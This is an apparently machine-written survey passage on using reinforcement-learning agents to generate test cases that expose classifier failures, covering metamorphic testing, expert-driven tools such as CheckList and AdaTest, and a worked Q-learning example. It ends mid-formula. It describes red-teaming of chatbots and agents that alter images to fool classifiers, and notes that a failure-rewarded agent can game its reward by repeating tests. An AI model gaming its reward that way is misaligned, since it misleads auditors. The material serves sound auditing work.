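# Reinforcement-Learning Test Case Generation for Auditing Machine-Learning Models with Minimal Human Feedback

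## Auditing a classifier by choosing its test inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The input may be a photograph, a chest X-ray or a row of figures about a loan applicant, and the output is a label such as "cat", "collapsed lung" or "refuse". Modern classifiers learn this mapping from labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rule they apply. An audit checks such a system against some standard, often before anyone relies on it. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a lending model treats two groups of applicants alike, or a hospital whether a scan reader works on its own patients. The classifier under audit is called the target model. A test case is an input to that model together with the output, or some property of the output, that the auditor expects.

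Most audits use test cases that people have already collected and labelled. An auditor can also generate new ones, for example by training a second program, called an audit agent, to produce inputs on which the target model fails. The agent learns by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. People then judge a few of its inputs instead of labelling thousands, as they would for a conventional test. This approach is much more work than running a standard test, and the reason to use it is how standard tests are scored.

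### What an average hides

The standard measure of a classifier is accuracy. Developers keep part of their labelled data out of training, run the finished model on it and count how often the output matches the label. If 9,400 of 10,000 outputs match, accuracy is 94%. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) point out in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* that this practice reveals average-case performance, which is how often the model is right on a typical mix of inputs. Worst-case evaluation searches for the inputs on which the model does worst, however few they are.

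A model can have high average accuracy and still fail badly on some kinds of input, because errors cluster. A failure region is a set of similar inputs on which the target model tends to be wrong, and a small one barely changes the average. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, trained a classifier to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, then sorted 68,496 test images into 15 groups by their visual features and the classifier's own outputs. In one group of 738 images, the classifier was right 5% of the time. That group is about 1% of the test set, so near-total failure on it lowers overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. The 5% figure should be read with caution, because only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant. Nearly all the errors must therefore be false alarms, and a method that groups images partly by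 the classifier's output tends to collect false alarms together. Still, the same method applied to chest X-rays found groups with accuracy below 60% when most groups were near 90%, and splitting the patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex did not reveal these low-accuracy groups.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows why the location of a model's errors matters more than their number. It examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. The model's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 on patients with a chest drain, the treatment for a collapsed lung, and 0.77 on patients without one. The model therefore did best on patients whom doctors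 had already treated and worst on untreated patients, who were in danger. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set came with a drain, the overall score mostly reflected the easier, treated group.

Better models still have this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models questions that most people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and close variants of the same question. The exam did not test classifiers. The researchers also built it from questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, so the gap in everyday use is probably smaller.

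### Why random testing runs out

Finding rare failures by random testing can take thousands of labelled inputs. Suppose failures make up 0.1% of the input distribution, the mix of inputs the model will receive in use. Each random input misses them with probability 0.999, so 1,000 independent random inputs all miss them with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. There is roughly another 37% chance of finding exactly one failure, which an auditor could easily blame on a bad photograph or a wrong label. Getting the chance of a complete miss below 5% takes about 3,000 labelled inputs.

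Random testing takes more trials as failures get rarer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least 1/ε random trials to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. In their example, a carmaker that can tolerate one at-fault crash per 100 million miles would have to drive at least that far to show that it meets this limit. Random testing can be even less effective than this rule implies, because the rule assumes that the test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs in use. If a hospital's test archive contains no portable X-rays, testing on it won't reveal failures on them, however many images are used.

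Searching for failures can take far fewer runs than random sampling. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand and very rarely fell over. Finding a fall took a median of 110,000 runs with random starting positions, but only 33 when a learned predictor of failure chose them. Most audits lack two advantages of this experiment. The predictor learned from records of earlier, clumsier versions of the same humanoid, which an outside auditor would seldom have. A fall is also easy to detect because the head drops below a set height, whereas no check that simple can show that a classifier has mislabelled a new photograph.

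### Black-box access and the two costs of an audit

An auditor's options depend on the access that the target model's owner allows. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur define black-box access as the ability only to query a model on inputs the auditor chooses and see the outputs. A query is one run of the target model on one input. They compare the model to a car, which an auditor with black-box access can crash-test. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect every part.

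Researchers disagree on how much black-box audits can achieve. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that such audits are not enough. In Cen and Alur's summary of the case, black-box auditors struggle to form a global picture of a system's behaviour, cannot study its components separately, may draw misleading results from simple tests and cannot suggest remedies. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur accept that broader access allows deeper audits, but hold that black-box access is the minimum for an informative one. That minimum is enough for finding inputs that fail, because a failure can be identified from the input and output alone. The objections of Casper and colleagues are stronger when the auditor wants to explain or repair the failure.

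A black-box audit uses two main resources, queries to the model and human feedback. Each query usually takes little computing, but Cen and Alur note that a cap on queries may be appropriate, since an outsider with enough of them could reconstruct the model. Human feedback is any judgement a person gives during the audit, such as a label, a score or a verdict on a suspected failure. If a query takes a hundredth of a second and a label takes ten seconds of a person's time, 100,000 queries take about 17 minutes and 100,000 labels take about 280 hours. That much labelling is impractical if it requires an expert such as a radiologist. An auditor will therefore want to use more queries, within any cap, if doing so reduces the number of labels needed.

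### Judging an input that nobody has labelled

Newly generated inputs, unlike those in a collected test set, have no stored labels, so an audit needs another way to decide whether the target model's output is right. Whatever makes that decision is called a test oracle, and it can be a label, a rule or a person. In conventional software testing, the programmer writes down the expected output for each input. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) explains that machine-learning systems have no such defined values to compare against. A simple program that labeled every new photograph correctly could serve as the oracle, but it would also make the classifier unnecessary.

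One way around this is to run a second model built for the same task and treat disagreement as a sign of error. This requires extra runs, and both models may make the same mistake. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists this cross-referencing among the popular oracles for machine learning, along with metamorphic relations. Metamorphic relations matter more for generated tests.

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how outputs should change, or stay the same, when an input changes in a given way. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed testing with such rules in a 1998 technical report, available online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). Their method builds each new test from one that the program has apparently passed, without an oracle. For example, the sine of 1.234 equals the sine of π − 1.234, so a tester who doesn't know the correct value can still tell that a program has a bug if it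 returns different numbers for the two.

For images, the rule can be that a slightly rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat. The auditor takes a photograph that the target model classifies as "cat", rotates it by five degrees and queries the model again. If the output is now "fox", the auditor knows, without anyone labelling either picture, that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. If the original photograph already has a trusted label, the auditor can apply it to the rotated copy too and tell which output is wrong. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) rotate and darken photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, change their colour saturation, and keep the original labels as the correct answers.

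Auditors can also use relations to test models on tabular data. In lending, for example, a higher income should not turn an approval into a refusal. If the target model approves an applicant who earns 40,000 a year and refuses an otherwise identical applicant who earns 45,000, the auditor has found a failure without knowing whether either applicant deserved the loan. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) addresses how to test black-box models for monotonicity, the requirement that the output move in one direction as a given feature rises. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) gives another example from credit scoring, where the predicted chance of default should rise with the number of overdue payments.

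A relation is a weaker oracle than a label, because a model that classifies both the upright and the tilted cat as "dog" passes the rotation test. Relations also stop holding if the auditor changes the input too much. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a photograph darkened to black shows no cat. In the loan example, if the table also records the ratio of debt to income, raising the income without changing the ratio implies that the applicant's debt has risen too, so a refusal may be correct. A valid test case is an input that could occur in use and whose correct answer is known, and someone who understands the data has to decide which changes keep a test case valid. Metamorphic relations therefore still require human judgement, but people use it to write a few rules instead of labelling many inputs.

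An auditor who has a rule must still find where the model breaks it. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a simple sanity check will rarely reveal non-monotonic behaviour, because a violation may appear only at particular combinations of the other features. One of its example datasets describes criminal defendants using 13 features, which would allow ten trillion possible records if each feature could take just ten values.

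### How an agent learns where to look

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step the agent observes a state (its current situation), picks an action and receives a reward (a number that is higher for better results). Training adjusts the policy, the agent's rule for choosing an action from the current state, so that the agent collects more reward over time. Specialists formalise this loop as a Markov decision process. In the image audit by Sagar and colleagues, the state is a photograph and the action is one of 125 combinations of rotation, darkening and saturation. The target model classifies the altered photograph. The agent receives −1 if the label is right, and a reward that grows with the model's confidence in the label if it is wrong. The agent picks alterations at random at first, then increasingly favours those that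 have worked on similar photographs. The researchers keep a large share of its choices random to the end so that it continues to explore.

An auditor could try all 125 alterations on every photograph without training an agent, but 50,000 photographs would require 6.25 million queries. Auditors train an agent in the hope of amortised search, where what it learns on early inputs lets it find failures on later ones with fewer queries.

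### Finding failures, estimating their frequency, attacking

An audit agent aims to find failures. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this falsification, the search for any case that violates a stated requirement. One such case proves that the model can fail. Finding none proves much less, though confidence grows as the search widens. A long list of failures may also have little variety, because falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). An auditor therefore wants informative test cases, meaning valid ones that reveal failures the auditor did not already know about.

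Estimating how often a model fails in use requires test inputs in the same proportions as in use, or a correction for the difference. If an agent makes the target model fail on 400 of 1,000 queries, the model's error rate in use is not 40%, because the agent was searching for inputs that cause failures. Finding failing inputs can also require more testing than estimating the failure rate. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 prompts to a language model whose responses vary from run to run. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts known to produce an unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the rate, but missed about half of the failing prompts found with 150.

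An attacker needs only one input that produces the output he wants, and it need not resemble anything the model would receive in ordinary use. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels "race car" with over 99% confidence after someone adds calculated noise too faint to see. A camera is very unlikely to produce that noise by accident. An auditor cares at least as much about failures that arise naturally, and wants to find many kinds of them. The techniques still overlap, and an attacker and an auditor sometimes find the same flaw. For example, a loan applicant who discovers that declaring a lower income gets the loan approved can exploit the flaw, while an auditor who finds the same pair of applications can have the lender fix it.

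## What domain experts' hand-picked tests find and miss

The usual alternative to a search program is a domain expert who thinks of inputs on which the model might fail and tries them. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, object that this manual work is costly, hard to scale and subject to human bias. The full case against relying on experts makes four claims: they test what they already suspect, they vary one factor at a time although failures often need a combination, their time is scarce, and the last failure they found guides what they try next. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and nearly all of it comes from models that process text, where researchers have watched human testers most closely.

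### How experts choose

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, observed six researchers looking for errors in a sentiment classifier, a model that labels a text as positive or negative. Each researcher had worked on the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. They began with what they knew. One recalled research showing that such models handle negation badly, and another wanted to test gender stereotypes about the workplace. When they found a failure, they guessed at its cause and tested the guess. After the model labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one expert suspected that it would mislabel any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half.

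Past incidents are another source of tests. The team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier kept its own test sets for known trouble spots such as negation and emojis, and added new examples when it fixed a bug that staff or customers had reported (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Beyond Accuracy*). Testers can also start from a list of risks. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes one for fields such as healthcare, with six categories that include factual errors, privacy leaks and unfair treatment of groups. Zhou drew the list from the literature and from experience with one clinical research platform, and did not measure whether testers who use it find more problems.

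The best-studied checklist is CheckList, the tool that Ribeiro and colleagues built. It is a table whose rows are capabilities that a language model should have, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple inputs with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a place name, and expects the same output.
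- A directional test expects the output to move a certain way. For example, adding an insult to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations under other names. To fill the table quickly, testers write sentence templates with slots for words such as a negation, a verb and a noun, and the software generates every combination. Tests chosen this way showed that commercial classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

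Such deliberate testing seems to be uncommon. Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, asked 34 practitioners how they discover problems with fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Most relied on metrics, user feedback and checks of the model's input features, and generating adversarial samples was the least used method. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, read the test code of 11 open-source projects. Engineers tested 17 properties, but only 20% to 30% of them frequently. Fairness was most common in recommendation systems, where its share was still only about 6%. Both samples are small, but they suggest that a team with an expert picking tests by hand already does more than most.

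### Testing what they already suspect

An experiment with CheckList provides the clearest evidence that testers overlook whole areas. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. A third of them had no guidance, a third had the list of capabilities, and a third had both the list and the templates.

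| Average per person | No guidance | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Inputs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Testers given a short written list found more than twice as many bugs. The unguided testers could presumably have written a test for negation, but none of them did. Only one of the 18 had worked on this task before, so specialists might need the list less. But the Microsoft team knew its classifier very well, and in a five-hour session with CheckList it still tested capabilities it had never considered and found many new bugs.

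*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a less rigid aid called Weaver. It uses a language model to suggest concepts related to the topic of the audit and shows them as a branching map, so a tester who starts at "online toxicity" might move on to "spreading misinformation". Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT could identify a text's stance on feminism or climate change, spending 30 minutes with Weaver and 30 without. With Weaver, they found 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these fell into 47.7% more clusters of similar ideas.

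People using Weaver did not find more failures, however. The average was about 11 failing tests with or without it. Yang and colleagues expect a difference in longer sessions, once people without the tool run out of ideas, but they did not run any. The experiment therefore supports the claim that testers search narrowly, but not that this makes them find fewer failures, at least within half an hour. Testing with Weaver also left gaps. Its users rarely looked at women in science and engineering, a subject that people without it did explore.

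### One factor at a time

The image audit by Sagar and colleagues involves 125 combinations of rotation, darkening and saturation. Suppose these come from five levels of each property, including no change. Changing one property at a time then covers only 13 combinations, the original and four other levels of each property. If the model fails only on photographs that are both tilted and dark, none of the 13 will show it. Sagar and colleagues also say it is infeasible to test every combination of factors that could make a large model fail.

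Some failures occur only when an input combines several features. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) gives examples from Microsoft's sentiment classifier. The classifier correctly labeled "I will not be coming back" as negative, but switched to positive when the writer added "I am sure I can find a better place". Its confidence in a positive label was 0 for "This is not good", 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". A tester who stopped after one plain negation passed would have missed these failures.

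None of these studies measured whether experts vary one factor at a time, but some of their findings suggest that experts don't always do so. The experts whom Rastogi and colleagues observed deliberately mixed praise and complaint in one sentence, and CheckList's templates vary several slots at once. In the Weaver study, people without the tool came up with combinations that the language model's map lacked, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. Experts seem able to combine factors when they have a reason to connect them. They are more likely to miss combinations that have no apparent logic, such as a particular mix of values across the 13 columns of a defendant's record.

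### What an hour of expert time buys

Writing tests is slow. The Microsoft team thought of roughly 30 tests in its session but had time to write only about 20, even though the researchers helped with the programming. In the two-hour experiment, an unguided tester produced about 42 inputs in total, while a tester with templates produced roughly 2,700.

Writing more inputs does not always uncover more bugs, though. People with only the list wrote about 50 inputs each and found 5.5 bugs on average, while people who also had templates produced over 50 times as many inputs and found 6.2. Ribeiro and colleagues report that some testers had the right idea but missed the bug because their examples lacked variety. Still, most of the gain came from knowing what to test, so an audit agent that produces thousands of near-copies of one failure would be repeating the less useful part of the work.

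Ribeiro and Lundberg observe that people write tests slowly but can quickly judge whether a test is valid. Their tool, AdaTest, therefore leaves most of the writing to a language model (GPT-3 in the experiments), which takes a few existing tests and generates dozens of similar ones. AdaTest runs these through the target model and ranks them by how badly the model does. A person looks only at the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics. The language model then uses the kept tests as examples for the next round.

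Ten people with a background in machine learning tried both AdaTest and CheckList in eight-minute tasks, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In a second experiment, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a toxicity filter would flag. They found them about ten times as fast with AdaTest as when they typed their own statements. They all used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the increase.

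Rastogi and colleagues then extended AdaTest into AdaTest++, which lets testers ask for tests in plain language and offers reusable requests modelled on the six experts' strategies. Six industry practitioners, auditing without supervision for half an hour, found 0.83 failures per minute. Earlier AdaTest users had found between 0.6 and 2 per minute, but they had narrower tasks and starting examples. The study shows that less experienced people can use the experts' strategies, but without a control group it can't show how much the strategies help.

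Lack of time can also keep teams from fixing the failures they find. Half of the practitioners Baldassarre and colleagues questioned said their team had found a problem and not fixed it. Of the 12 who gave a reason, seven said a fix would have taken too long. A longer list of failures helps such a team only if someone can pick out the important ones.

### Following the last failure

The Weaver study recorded the order in which people explored. Students without the tool found new areas at first but later mostly refined concepts they already had. The gap between them and Weaver's users widened over time. This fits the second habit of the six experts, who used each failure to look for the next one.

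Errors cluster, so it is sensible to search near a known failure, but testers who stop when that search finds little more can miss other bugs. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, testers repaired a model over many rounds, until further failures became hard to find and they thought they had nearly finished. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) reports that CoDev, another tool that uses GPT-3, quickly found about five more kinds of bug for each concept in that repaired model.

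Repetition is the best-supported complaint about human testers, but it is a weak argument for replacing them with an agent. Automatic methods also tend to repeat tests, and an agent rewarded for every failure can collect more reward by repeating a test that works. It will search more widely than a person only if its reward discourages repetition.

### Sharing the audit with AI assistants

The experiments up to 2024 mostly counted concepts and failures. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, also examined how AI help affects the tester's judgement. They divided an audit into steps and decided who should do each one. An AI assistant suggests attacks and the auditor chooses among them. The auditor alone reads the target's replies and decides how to continue. Other assistants flag possible failures and draft the report, and the auditor confirms or changes their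 work. Another assistant groups the finished reports. Professional staff decide which failures matter.

The researchers had 71 students audit a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with this help and 12 minutes without it, in varying order. The average success rate of their attacks was 14.2% with help and 4.0% without, although 35 students had no success in either round. With help, students also tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. Individual students searched narrowly without help, but as a group they still covered every kind of attack, so recruiting more testers with different backgrounds is another way to broaden the search.

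The rise in successes is hard to interpret because the students decided what counted as a success, and the assistants influenced them. The flagging assistant reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those. They did not accept everything, since they counted only 51 attacks as successful, but they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. Some also copied the assistant's style of attack. After using a few suggestions, one student wrote prompts "that followed a similar style", so the suggestions had anchored the student much as a previous failure can.

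Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents", meaning the programs that attack a model to expose its faults. The four wanted to know whether such programs were up to date, and one warned that their prompts can "converge upon averages". The students' behaviour is the more serious finding for an audit that uses a person as its test oracle, because a person's verdict is little use as a check if they have simply accepted the program's.

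### What an expert knows and an agent must be told

One argument for hand-picked tests is that experts know which inputs can occur, which errors matter and what the right answer is. A reinforcement-learning agent has this knowledge only if someone supplies it through rules, limits on the agent's actions or part of its reward.

In the AdaTest experiment, participants wrote political statements from their own side and, in role-play, from the other side. Independent raters confirmed the tests about twice as often when participants expressed their own views, which shows the value of knowing which inputs occur in practice. As for which errors matter, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (2024) acknowledges that a reinforcement-learning agent may find failures of little interest for the application, and has a person give one to four judgements after the search.

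An expert's greatest advantage may be knowing the right answer. When AdaTest's language model suggested that "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, a person had to notice the mistake. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) measures how often such mistakes happen. It had 378 people read texts, including some that automatic methods had altered to fool a classifier. The readers gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts but only 71.9% of the altered ones. For five of the nine methods, they disagreed with the original label on more than a quarter of the texts. In many of these cases, the alteration had probably changed the right answer and the classifier had made no mistake.

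People also make this error when their task is to produce failures. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 online workers to change single words in film reviews, without changing the meaning, until a sentiment classifier got the reviews wrong. The workers fooled it on 48.8% of the reviews, but independent readers found that only 58% of these successes still had their original sentiment, so about 28% of all attempts produced a real failure. By the same calculation, four automatic search methods produced real failures on 33% to 92% of the same reviews. These methods kept the sentiment in 82% to 93% of their successes, which is better than the 2023 readers' verdicts would suggest. The validity of machine-made tests evidently depends on the method and the texts.

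The workers used far fewer queries than the automatic methods. They needed 10.9 on average for a success, while some of the automatic methods needed thousands. But they were slow, taking nearly two hours on average for four reviews, partly because the task required at least 15 changes to each. Mozes and colleagues report that academic researchers in language processing did even worse than the online workers. These researchers were experts in the technology rather than in film reviews, but anybody can tell whether a review is favourable. Experts should have a much larger advantage in a field such as radiology, where outsiders cannot judge the right answer.

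People with good tools can also beat an automatic method. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) describes AdaVision, a counterpart of AdaTest for images. Its users found close to twice as many failures as people with a similar tool that did not adapt to earlier results. The groups of images they identified had failure rates two to three times as high as those found by Domino, a program that sorts a model's errors into clusters. Domino does not use reinforcement learning and is limited to an existing collection of images, so the result is weak evidence of how people would compare with an audit agent.

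### No direct contest between agents and experts

No known study compares a reinforcement-learning agent with domain experts on the same model with the same budget, so the claim that agents are better rests on indirect evidence. Mozes and colleagues made the closest comparison, in which people and programs attacked the same classifier, but it involved neither reinforcement learning nor domain experts.

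More recently, Jain and colleagues trained an agent to write questions about a photograph that a second model, which can read images and text, is likely to answer wrongly. The second model answered 47.6% of the agent's valid questions incorrectly. The rate was 37.0% for a version trained to imitate questions from existing collections of known failures, many of them assembled by hand, and 32.2% for an untrained version. Imitation training also made the questions less varied, lowering their diversity score from 56.3 to 43.8. This drop is consistent with people's tests covering a narrow range, though imitation training can narrow a model's output whatever the examples are.

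The agent had one important advantage in this comparison because it could adapt to the target model, whereas the people who built the collections worked with other models and never saw the target's answers. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain, because another AI model judged the answers, and it agreed with human judges on 75% of a sample. A fair comparison would give the experts and the agent the same number of queries and the same hours of human time, including time spent designing the agent's reward. Judges who did not know where each test came from would then check whether it was valid and count the distinct failure regions each side had found.

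## Test generation as a reinforcement-learning problem

Before an agent can search for failures, someone has to describe the audit as a Markov decision process, which formalizes the loop of states, actions and rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The description needs care because it determines which failures the agent can reach, however well it learns.

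### The parts of the process

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) defines the process by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for moving between states, a reward and a discount factor. The auditor must also decide when to end an episode, which is one run of the search from a fresh input.

Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, train an agent to alter an image until a classifier mislabels it. In one version, the decision process has these parts:

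- The state is the current image, its correct label and the probability that the target model gives each class.
- An action picks five of the image's 3,072 colour values and changes each by up to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The transition takes one query. If the edit lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, the edited image becomes the current one. Otherwise the agent keeps the old image.
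- The reward is the drop in the logarithm of that confidence.
- The discount factor is 0.99.
- The episode ends when the model gives a wrong label or the agent reaches a limit on steps.

In a loan audit, the state could be an applicant's record and the model's decision on it, and an action could be a change to one column. The state has to include everything the reward depends on. For example, the rule that a higher income must not turn an approval into a refusal compares the decisions before and after income is raised. If the state held only the record, the agent would sometimes get a reward for a refusal and sometimes not, and nothing in the state would explain the difference.

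The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its full value. With γ = 0.9, a failure found five steps later is worth about 0.59 of one found immediately. *PABBO* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to black-box optimisation, describes the factor as the policy's degree of myopia. Some discounting suits an audit because each extra step requires another query.

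### What the agent may change

Auditors can let the agent create an input from scratch, edit named properties of an existing input, or change its raw values. This choice affects which failures the agent can find.

An agent that composes an input chooses its factors one at a time. In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), the agent sets nine factors of a computer-drawn scene, such as the lighting and the viewpoint, with 100 options for each. There are 10^18 possible scenes, but the agent considers only 100 options at a time, taking its earlier choices into account. It needs no starting photograph, so it can find failures on scenes very different from anything in a collected test set.

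Composing an input requires a program that turns the agent's choices into a realistic input, and the agent cannot find failures that depend on something the program never produces. The choices must also determine the correct answer. They do for a picture rendered from a 3D model of a lamp, but not for an invented loan applicant, because nobody knows whether that applicant would have repaid. Invented records can also be impossible, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of employment, unless earlier choices restrict later ones.

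Editing named properties avoids some of these problems because the agent starts from a real input. The photograph audit by Sagar and colleagues works this way and has a second mode in which the agent changes the properties in small steps. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) uses the same design for tables, with each action changing one feature of a record, though its purpose is to advise people on how to change an unfavourable decision.

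Failures found by editing named properties are easy to describe, for example "the model refuses this applicant when income rises". The original label or a metamorphic relation often still applies after the edit and can serve as the oracle. But the agent can only find failures that involve the listed properties. An agent that can only rotate and darken X-rays will not discover that the model relies on chest drains. The agent also starts from inputs the auditor already has, so it cannot produce cases of a kind of patient missing from the archive.

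An agent that alters raw values needs no list of properties and can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to list. However, auditors usually cap the total change so that the correct label still holds, and Shu and colleagues note that such searches tend to stay close to the starting image. Rotating a photograph by five degrees changes most of its pixels, so an agent that edits five values at a time under a tight cap will not find a failure caused by rotation. The failures it finds can also be artificial, such as when added noise caused a picture of a sloth to be labeled "race car". In a table, raw edits can break the relationships between columns.

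Some designs make raw edits more manageable. *Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma and Feng, 2025) first compresses the image into a short list of numbers. The agent raises or lowers one of these numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image. This gives the agent far fewer actions to choose from, but the numbers have no names, so a person still has to work out what changed. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent that can add distortion and also remove earlier distortion that has proved less useful.

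Named properties are usually the best starting point for an audit, because they make it easiest to keep test cases valid and explain failures. Composition is worth the extra work when the auditor has a trustworthy generator and wants to look beyond the collected data. Raw edits are best for testing resistance to deliberate attack.

### Q-learning and a loan model that punishes a higher income

Once the process is defined, the agent needs a way to learn which edits lead to failures. Q-learning gives each pair of state and action a value, Q(s, a). This estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions afterwards. After every step, the agent corrects the estimate:

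Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state before the edit, a is the edit, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's highest current value estimate for any action a′ in s′, or zero if the episode has ended. The expression in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the one based on the latest step, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that difference the agent removes in one update.

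Suppose a loan model approves an applicant who earns 40,000 a year. The agent raises the income to 45,000, and the model still approves. The agent then raises it to 50,000, and the model refuses, which breaks the rule about higher incomes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for this violation and 0 for everything else, and the episode ends. All values start at zero, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent updates its values in the order it made the edits.

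In the first episode, the updates are:

- First rise: 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0
- Second rise: 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5

The agent then makes the same two edits again:

- First rise: 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225
- Second rise: 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.75

| After episode | Value of first rise | Value of second rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
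| Many | close to 0.9 | close to 1 |

The first rise never earns a reward itself, but it gains value in the second episode because it leads to a state where the agent now expects one. If the discount factor were zero, the first rise's value would stay at zero, and the agent would not learn to prefer it to any other first edit.

With updates in this order, credit moves back one edit per episode. A failure that takes five edits would need five successful episodes before the first edit gained any value. Updating in reverse order would pass some credit to every edit within a single episode. Q-learning can also store past steps and learn from them again, which moves credit back without new queries to the target model.

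The agent must first find the failure by chance. If it picks at random from ten possible edits, it will choose two income rises in a row once in 100 attempts on average. In a common approach called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest value otherwise. With a larger ε, the agent finds new failures sooner but makes less use of the known ones.

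The transition rule can also make this failure impossible to find. Domico and colleagues' agent discards any edit that doesn't lower the model's confidence in its original answer. A first income rise might well make the loan model more confident in its approval, as a higher income should. The agent would then return to 40,000 and never reach the refusal at 50,000. An auditor looking for failures that need several edits should let the agent keep edits that bring no immediate gain.

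A table of Q-values works only when there are few states. Real loan records have too many possible combinations, so auditors can replace the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q from the record. Sagar and colleagues use this method. The network gives similar applicants similar estimates, even if the agent has never seen one of them.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Q-learning has to find the highest-valued action at every step, which is easy with ten edits but hard when an edit can be any amount on a continuous scale. Policy-gradient methods skip the values and adjust the probabilities of the actions. The version that Shu and colleagues use can be written as:

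∇J(θ) ≈ (1/B) Σᵢ Σₜ Rᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ; θ)

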